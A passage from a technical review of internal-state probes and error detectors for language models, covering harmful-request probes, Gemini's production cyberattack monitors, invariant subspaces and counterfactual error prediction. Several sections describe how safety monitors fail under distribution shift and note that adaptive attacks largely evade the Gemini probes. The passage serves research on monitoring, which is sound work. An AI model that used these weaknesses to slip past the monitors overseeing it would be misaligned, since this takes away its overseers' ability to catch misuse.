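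Most of the drop came when the lists grew from two cities to three. With two, the model can check each city separately and never has to count. Longer lists seem to require a different computation, whose result is stored elsewhere in the hidden state or represented less clearly. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three.

The study did not check whether the models could solve these problems. If a model can't count the cities in a list, its hidden state doesn't encode whether a statement about the count is true, so even a good probe would score low. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

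Even adding an instruction to the prompt can change the direction. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on prompts that included the question. But different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements for use in a chat system should also test it with the system's actual prompt.

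Bao and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer between formats. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on short factual statements, generalized to exam questions, trivia and questions about a supplied text. Probe results on exam questions were almost the same whether the worked examples in the prompt were correct or incorrect, so the probes seemed to respond to the final answer rather than the examples before it.

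The transferred probes generally did better on the exam questions than probes trained on exam questions. The information must therefore have been in the model, and the retrained probes' weaker result reflects their training data more than the model. When a retrained probe fails, including on text with typing errors, the failure does not by itself prove that the model has lost the information.

### Probes for harmful requests

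Developers also train probes to recognize harmful requests. A probe reuses hidden states the model already computes, so it takes far less computation than having a second language model check every prompt. Arguments for these probes often rely on their high accuracy on familiar data, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this accuracy can be misleading.

They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca with harmful requests from one of two other collections. On new examples from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. The table gives the share of requests that the probes flagged as harmful in three collections they had not seen, for two of the models:

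| Model | Source of harmful training examples | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Low accuracy on harmful requests does not by itself prove that a probe has learned the wrong thing. A probe could rank every harmful request above every harmless one and still miss all the harmful ones if its scores on the new data fell below the cut-off, and a new cut-off would fix this. But in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly requests than of the harmful HarmBench ones. Lowering the cut-off in those cases would catch more harmful requests but would not remove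 the existing false alarms.

Sentence form is one possible cause. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions, so a probe could do well in training by telling the two forms apart. A direction that tracks the word "language" in questions about France's official language has the same problem. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar datasets, so doing well on the original test did not require recognizing harm.

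Three further experiments tested for the cues more directly. In the first, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests, which is over-invariance because their output stayed the same when the harmful content was removed. After GPT-4o had also reworded the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a separate set of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

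The rewording result would be stronger with a matching test on harmful requests. A probe that treats everything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would correctly pass reworded requests about bread, but it would also miss reworded requests about bombs. The tests would show that rewording had removed a misleading cue only if the probe passed the harmless requests and flagged the harmful ones.

The experiments show what the probes learned from these training sets, but not that models fail to represent harm. The sets contained few harmless requests that looked like harmful ones, so the probes could fit the training data without separating being harmful from looking harmful. Retraining the probes with added requests like the one about bread, labelled as harmless, would test whether the hidden states contain a better signal.

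### Probes in a deployed system

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini come closer to that approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems can ask for very similar help. The training data therefore included harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, as well as conversations with several turns.

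The shift in prompt length caused the most trouble. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. One cause is that a plain linear probe averages its scores for individual tokens, so a few important lines in a long document hardly affect the result.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this but makes chance errors more likely. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the cut-off. A prompt of 100 tokens would then raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. One of the new designs averages the scores within a moving window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single stray token matters less.

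Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on data that differed from both the training data and the data used to set the cut-off. The test data included long prompts, known attempts to get around safeguards, and automated attacks, none of which appeared in training. The error measure gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. On that measure, their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

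Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini.

This paper is the best evidence here that probes for harmful requests can survive a change of distribution. Its findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini, though Google is reporting on its own system. New probe designs solved only the problem of input length, and broad transfer also required varied training data. Attacks that adapt to the monitor remained about as successful as before, and other shifts, including long conversations, are only partly solved.

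The probes' success does not depend on finding an invariant direction. Several are small nonlinear networks, and their accuracy varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained many and kept the best. Broad data and careful testing can produce a useful monitor even if no one knows which feature it detects. Such a monitor helps catch misuse but does little for transparency.

### Telling models apart

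Dasgupta and colleagues, who proposed invariant subspaces, instead tested whether the subspaces can identify a model under distribution shift. For each model, they projected hidden states from selected layers onto the invariant subspaces and joined the results into one vector, the model's signature. They compared a test model's signature with those of the nine original models and picked the most similar.

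The test models included fine-tuned and distilled versions. Fine-tuning used about 52,000 examples from Alpaca and LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Distillation trained a smaller model to imitate the original's outputs. The subspaces and layers always came from the original model. In three groups of sentences, accuracy was 89–96% for the original models, 87–95% for the fine-tuned versions and 86–93% for the distilled ones. Guessing among nine models would give 11%.

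The paper also compares methods, averaged over four models:

| Version | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Invariant subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 84.0% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| Distilled | 81.3% | 84.7% | 92.3% |

PCA isn't designed to separate meaning from wording, yet it identified the original models 86% of the time. Most of the success can therefore be achieved without invariance to paraphrase. Dasgupta and colleagues see the invariant subspaces' remaining advantage over PCA as a sign that these subspaces capture how each model organizes meaning.

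A signature can identify a model without containing any meaning. Suppose each model added its own fixed vector to every hidden state. The vector would cancel out when the method finds the subspace, because that step uses only differences between sentences. But it would still affect the signature, which uses whole hidden states. Attribution could then be perfect even if the rest of the signature were noise. Subtracting each model's average hidden state before the comparison would test how much of the accuracy comes from these fixed vectors.

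The results for distilled models are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The student for Llama 3 8B was TinyLlama, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. One cannot project a vector of 2,048 numbers onto a subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the paper does not explain how it handled this mismatch.

Five of the nine teachers also had the same student model, Phi-3-Mini. Training adjusted each student only to match its teacher's outputs, yet the method reportedly identified the right teacher from the student's hidden states 86–93% of the time. That would be a striking result about distillation that needs its own explanation.

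### The test on web queries

The paper's other test uses 200 web search queries from MS MARCO, a public collection. Dasgupta and colleagues kept each model's subspace fixed and plotted the projections for all nine models together. For comparison, they projected the same hidden states onto 32 random directions.

The paper measures separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points from the same model, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other model. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75, and if a and b are equal, it is 0. The paper interprets the invariant subspaces' higher scores as a sign that these subspaces generalize beyond the sentences used to find them.

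The silhouette score measures how well the projections separate different models, but a diagnostic tool has to detect differences in meaning within one model. If a model's projections for all 200 queries fell on almost the same point, far from the points of the other models, its silhouette score would be nearly perfect, but the projection would be useless for telling a question about taxes from one about tomatoes.

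The plotting method is also likely to produce some separation. Each model has its own 32 axes, and Llama's first axis is not aligned with Gemma's. Two models that organized meaning in the same way, apart from a rotation, could appear as two distinct clusters.

The 200 queries don't include reworded versions or versions with a changed meaning, unlike the new groups of sentences on which Ahtesham and Zhong tested invariant atoms. The test therefore doesn't show whether the subspaces are insensitive to wording, or sensitive to meaning, in ordinary questions.

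### A new subspace for every model

If the subspaces are as distinctive as the attribution results suggest, a tool built for one model will not work on another. The numbers that specify a direction in one model mean something unrelated in another, even when their hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Developers will need to find a new subspace for each model and repeat any checks of what the directions represent.

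Light fine-tuning may be an exception. The small fall in attribution accuracy suggests that it moves the hidden states only slightly. But the test would not detect a change in which directions respond to meaning, so a developer would still have to measure that on the updated model.

The work also grows with the number of topics if each topic needs its own subspace, as the paper describes. Extracting hidden states for one group of sentences takes about a minute per model, or roughly 23 hours for all 1,400 groups. Nine models would take 210 hours. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate 150 hours of computing for the entire study, so some of their experiments may have used fewer groups. A probe for a single property, such as whether a request is harmful, also needs retraining for each model, but one probe can cover many topics if its training data cover them.

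## Predicting individual errors from internal features

Detecting failures means predicting whether the model's answer to a single new input is wrong, without knowing the right answer. A detector scores each answer and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. Developers can build the detector using questions whose answers they know, but it has to work on later questions, which may be of a different kind.

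The simplest score for predicting errors is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal features predict errors better than confidence does after a distribution shift. They intervened on hidden states to find directions that influence the model's answer, and used those directions as the features.

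### Five tasks and their altered versions

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. For each task, Huang and colleagues started with prompts that the model handled fairly well, then altered them in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate:

| Task | What the model has to do | Alterations | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies within a range | Different currency sign; typos | 96% → 91%; 96% → 80% |
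| IOI | Find the name that appears only once in a sentence | Chinese names; new wording | 98% → 83%; 98% → 71% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Japanese labels; different examples in the prompt | 90% → 86%; 90% → 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B"; a misleading fifth option | 65% → 60%; 65% → 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages; new wording | 97% → 96%; 97% → 92% |

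IOI is the task with Mary and Tom from the section on interventions. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to behave as if it did not know the Harry Potter series, and is then asked which book a passage from the series comes from. Naming the book or its author counts as an error.

### Finding a direction that the model uses

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which Huang and colleagues use to find their features. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to reach its answer. For PriceTag, the hypothesis has two true-or-false variables. The lower check is true if the price is above the lower bound, and the upper check is true if it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

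DAS then looks for the subspace that holds one of these variables, such as the lower check:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. The donor asks whether $7 is between $4 and $9, so both checks are true. The base asks whether $5 is between $8 and $12, so the lower check is false and the answer is "no".
2. Work out what the hypothesis predicts if the base prompt received the donor's lower check. Both checks would then be true, so the answer should change to "yes".
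3. Swap the donor's projection on a candidate subspace into the base prompt's hidden state and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable, and repeat over many pairs. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs per task.

Dasgupta and colleagues use the same swap, but their eigenvalue method picks directions by how far hidden states move along them, while DAS picks directions by their effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the lower check was easiest to find in layers 8–10 and the upper check in layers 11–12, both at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price.

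A search can succeed even when the hypothesis is false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that some mapping between a network and an algorithm always exists, and shows that researchers can learn complicated mappings even for networks that do not solve the task. DAS is less prone to this problem because it allows only linear subspaces, but it still needs testing on pairs it was not fitted to.

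### Two ways to predict an error

The first of Huang and colleagues' methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the internal variable from a new prompt still works when transplanted into familiar prompts. Suppose the new prompt uses a different currency sign and asks whether £7 is between £4 and £9, and the model answers "yes":

1. Infer the variables from the answer. A "yes" implies that both checks are true.
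2. Take a verified prompt, meaning one that the model is known to have answered correctly, in which only the lower check is false. The question about $5 is an example.
3. Swap the new prompt's lower check into the verified prompt. If the new prompt's hidden state really encodes "above the lower bound", the answer should change from "no" to "yes".
4. Repeat with other verified prompts, and do the same for the upper check. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

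If nine of ten swaps work, the score is 0.9 and the answer is probably right. If only four work, the model has probably reached its "yes" in some other way. A "no" is harder to interpret, because either check could have failed. The model also seems to skip the upper check when the lower one fails.

Value probing takes less compute because it requires no swaps. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on verified prompts to predict the variable's value from the subspace, then use the classifier's confidence as the score. A probability of 0.98 that the lower check is true suggests a reliable answer, while 0.55 suggests that the hidden state lies near the boundary between true and false.

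A linear classifier can give high scores to hidden states unlike any in its training data, although Huang and colleagues also expect these states to score low. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so if a typical hidden state two units away gets a probability of 0.88, an unfamiliar one ten units away gets more than 0.9999.

Both methods can miss errors in which the model clearly encodes the wrong value. If the hidden state for £10 clearly encodes "below £9", every swap gives the answer that the mistake implies. Huang and colleagues also allow the variable to be inferred from the prompt instead of the answer, which would catch this mistake. But in PriceTag and IOI, anyone who can infer the variables from the prompt already knows the right answer and does not need a detector.

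### Results on familiar and altered prompts

All the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On familiar prompts, the AUROC values were:

| Method | PriceTag | IOI | RAVEL | MMLU | UnlearnHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.682 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.895 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.804 | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
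| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.785 | 0.919 |

The ordinary probe, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, does almost as well here as counterfactual simulation, averaging 0.88 against 0.90. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps little as long as conditions stay the same.

The gap widens on altered prompts, as one alteration from each task shows:

| Alteration | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
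|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of the ten altered settings. On longer UnlearnHP passages, it scored 0.860, while confidence in the answer tokens alone scored 0.931.

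Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improves average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This gain appears to be in percentage points, because the published values fit a rise from about 0.72 for confidence to about 0.86 for counterfactual simulation, averaged over the ten altered settings. A relative gain of 13.84% would give an average of only 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with the method ranking first in eight settings.

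Part of the gain comes from probing the tokens and layers where DAS located the variables. Averaged over the ten settings, the ordinary probe scored 0.78 there and 0.71 on the last prompt token. Value probing averaged 0.75, only slightly better than confidence.

Tests with RAVEL give the clearest evidence that counterfactual simulation remains reliable under stronger shifts. The prompt contained two example cities from the same country, and the researchers varied the country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the AUROC was 0.90 for confidence and 0.93 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.69, but the AUROC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

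The evidence on rewording is less consistent. New wording in IOI reduced the ordinary probe's AUROC to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, while value probing still scored 0.81. In UnlearnHP, counterfactual simulation beat confidence by only 0.03, less than the standard deviation of its results across samples (0.06).

### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation needs a correct hypothesis about how the model solves the task, which researchers have for only a few tasks. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model tracks the position of the chosen option, not how it reasons about law or algebra. On familiar MMLU prompts, the method did slightly worse than confidence.

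The method also needs a set of verified prompts but no examples of errors, which is an advantage over ordinary probes when errors are rare. It takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate a new answer for every swap. PriceTag answers could take 98 tokens, so testing one variable with ten verified prompts would take about 980 steps instead of 98. Huang and colleagues did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

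No replication seems to have been published so far. The closest extension in 2026 is *Inside-Out*, which applies a similar idea to image models. It uses the interactions between a model's internal parts to choose a model for unlabelled data and to monitor the model's performance after deployment. Estimating how well a model does on a whole dataset is easier than finding its individual errors.

Some evidence also suggests that behaviour can be predicted without interventions. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced, using data that fitted more than one rule. Observing the models' attention patterns was enough to predict how they would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly,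 probably because the model computes these features equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

### Alarms that need no known mechanism

For most questions people ask a language model, nobody has worked out the mechanism behind the answer. Developers can instead monitor how unusual the hidden state is, how uncertain the model is, or how much its answers vary.

#### Distance from familiar data

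A distance alarm measures how far a new hidden state h lies from those of familiar inputs. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where μ is the average familiar hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula measures each direction relative to its normal variation. If familiar states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a movement of 10 gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second.

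Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the model answers it correctly. A question in Swahili may be far from the English questions used to build the alarm even if the model answers it correctly, and a question about a popular misconception may be close to them even though the model gets it wrong. After a shift, the distance can rise for every input, so the alarm may detect the shift without showing which answers are wrong.

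A related approach looks for inconsistency within a single response. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares six detectors on the same stored hidden states. One of them, DRIFT, uses differences between hidden states at several upper layers. Its AUROC for Qwen 3 32B on TruthfulQA was 0.67.

#### Uncertainty

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. If a share pₐ of the samples falls into group a, the entropy is −Σ pₐ log pₐ. Eight answers of "French" and two of "French and Breton" give 0.50, while ten identical answers give 0. Repeated sampling is slow, so researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, as Li, Ma and Wang (2026) note in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*.

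Uncertainty can also predict sensitivity to wording. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. On the PadChest dataset, one model changed 74% of its answers when the questions were reworded, even though it was 78.7% accurate. Fine-tuning reduced this share to 13%. The entropy of the output from a single run then predicted which answers would change, with an AUROC of 0.82. Setting aside the most uncertain 20% of cases lowered the error rate among the rest from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7%.

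The model's output probabilities from a single run can already predict changes in answers fairly well, at least in this medical setting, so they are a strong baseline for invariant subspaces to beat.

#### Disagreement across paraphrases

Different answers to equivalent questions cannot all be right, so disagreement is a warning sign. But a model can also be wrong under every wording of a question. Faghih and colleagues found that, of the TruthfulQA questions GPT-4.1 got wrong in their original wording, it got roughly 60% wrong under every wording. The share was similar for competition mathematics. Disagreement misses these errors unless the wrong answers differ from one another.

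Paraphrases can also improve a detector during training. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a detector of false statements to classify a text and its paraphrase the same way, which makes it less sensitive to wording. The paper creates the paraphrases by translating each text into another language and back. It reports improvements on 11 datasets without making the detector slower to run. The method does not use the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

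### How much do hidden states add?

A probe with a high AUROC may only repeat information that the output already contains. Li and colleagues tested this by building a strong detector from output information, including the answer's text and length, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. They then added hidden states from a layer 70% of the way through the model.

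They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the official identifier of a type of attack or software weakness, and an identifier that did not exist counted as an error. The other consisted of multiple-choice questions. The AUROC values were:

| Model and task | Output information | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
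| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the identifier task, hidden states predict errors well on their own, but adding them to the output information raises AUROC by at most 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because knowing which identifier Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.98. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a detector could learn which ones were invented. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on identifiers it has not seen.

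The multiple-choice results are more favourable to hidden states. Hidden states predicted errors slightly better than all the output information together for Qwen and clearly better for Llama. Llama often explained its choice, and adding the full explanation to the output information reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced the gain for Qwen from 0.029 to 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

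Li and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same kinds of question, so these figures do not measure how well the detectors work after a shift. They cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that probes on hidden states generalized to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline built on output probabilities. The contrast with Huang and colleagues' results suggests that the choice of internal feature matters more under shift than simply having access to hidden states.

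### A check based on invariance

Invariant subspaces suggest a different kind of check, which compares the stability of the model's internal state with the stability of its answers. It would work as follows:

1. Reword the question several times and discard rewordings that change the meaning.
2. Run the model on each wording, and record the answer and the last token's hidden state.
3. Project each hidden state onto an invariant subspace.
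4. Measure the spread of the projections, V = (1/n) Σ‖UUᵀ(hᵢ − h̄)‖², where h̄ is the average hidden state over the n wordings.
5. Compare V with the typical spread between questions with different meanings, and compare the result with the answers.

If questions with different meanings typically have a spread of 40, the projection is stable when V is 2. When V is 30, the model represents the wordings almost as differently as it represents different questions.

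The subspace has to be fitted to other questions, because directions fitted to a set of sentences will look stable on those sentences. Ahtesham and Zhong's shared frame would be a better starting point than a subspace for a single question because it covers many topics.

There seems to be no published test of this check, so it is only a proposal. Its results would fall into four cases:

| Projection | Answers | Possible explanation |
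|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The model treats the wordings as the same question, but its answer may be right or wrong |
| Stable | Change | Wording affects the answer through the nuisance component, or two answers are almost equally probable |
| Changes | Stable | The model reaches the same answer from different internal states, or gives a default answer |
| Changes | Change | The model interprets the wordings as different questions, or a rewording is faulty |

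A projection may also change because the subspace does not suit the topic. Researchers could help rule out such explanations by checking the paraphrases independently and testing the subspace on similar questions.

When the answers change between wordings, comparing them is enough to flag a possible error, and the projection can only help explain the cause. That explanation could be tested by swapping the nuisance component between two wordings, as suggested in the section on interventions. The projection may often stay stable while the answers change, since the swaps described there suggest that wording affects predictions mostly through the nuisance component.

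The projection provides an additional warning only when it changes across wordings but the answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers "French" under all five wordings, but its projections vary widely. The model might be close to giving a different answer under a sixth wording, or it might have several reliable ways to reach the right one. We would need data on how often such answers are wrong to know whether the warning is useful.

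#### The confident, consistent error

The check does not flag an error when both the projection and the answers are stable, even if the answer is wrong because the model learned a false fact.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across random samples. All four types of detector it tested had serious difficulty with them. Inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became more frequent. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect by checking whether a model's answers vary.

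Different models often make different self-consistent errors, so the study added hidden states from a second model to the detector. This significantly improved detection in three model families. The method works only where the two models don't make the same mistake.

The check also misses over-invariance unless it includes a question with a changed meaning, for which both the projection and the answer should change.

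A fair test of the proposal could follow the design of Li and colleagues. It would first predict errors from confidence and disagreement between answers, then add the spread of the projections as a predictor and measure the gain in AUROC. The test questions would have to include topics and styles that were not used to find the subspace.

### From AUROC to alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 50 errors. A detector that catches 80% of errors finds 40 of them. If it also raises an alarm on 10% of the 950 correct answers, it adds 95 false alarms:

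| | 10% false-alarm rate | 30% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
| All alarms | 135 | 325 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 12% |

If a distribution shift raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, someone who reviews every alarm has more than twice as much work but finds no more errors. This can happen even if the detector ranks answers as well as before. If the shift raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally, AUROC stays the same, but more correct answers exceed the old cut-off and trigger alarms.

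This problem is not visible in Huang and colleagues' test sets because they contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With 500 errors among 1,000 answers, the same detector would catch 400 errors and raise only 50 false alarms at the 10% rate, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how common errors are.

If the scores of right and wrong answers are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, one can still translate AUROC roughly into false alarms. Catching 80% of errors then requires an AUROC of about 0.93 for a 10% false-alarm rate and about 0.83 for a 30% rate. Counterfactual simulation averaged about 0.86 under the shifts that Huang and colleagues tested, which would mean a false-alarm rate of about 25%, compared with 50% for confidence. With 50 errors among 1,000 answers, that is about 235 false alarms instead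 of 475.

A shift usually also makes the model less accurate. If errors rise from 50 to 150 while the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the detector catches 120 errors and raises 255 false alarms. About the same share of alarms are real errors as before the shift (32%), but reviewers have 375 alarms to check instead of 135, and the detector misses 30 errors instead of 10.
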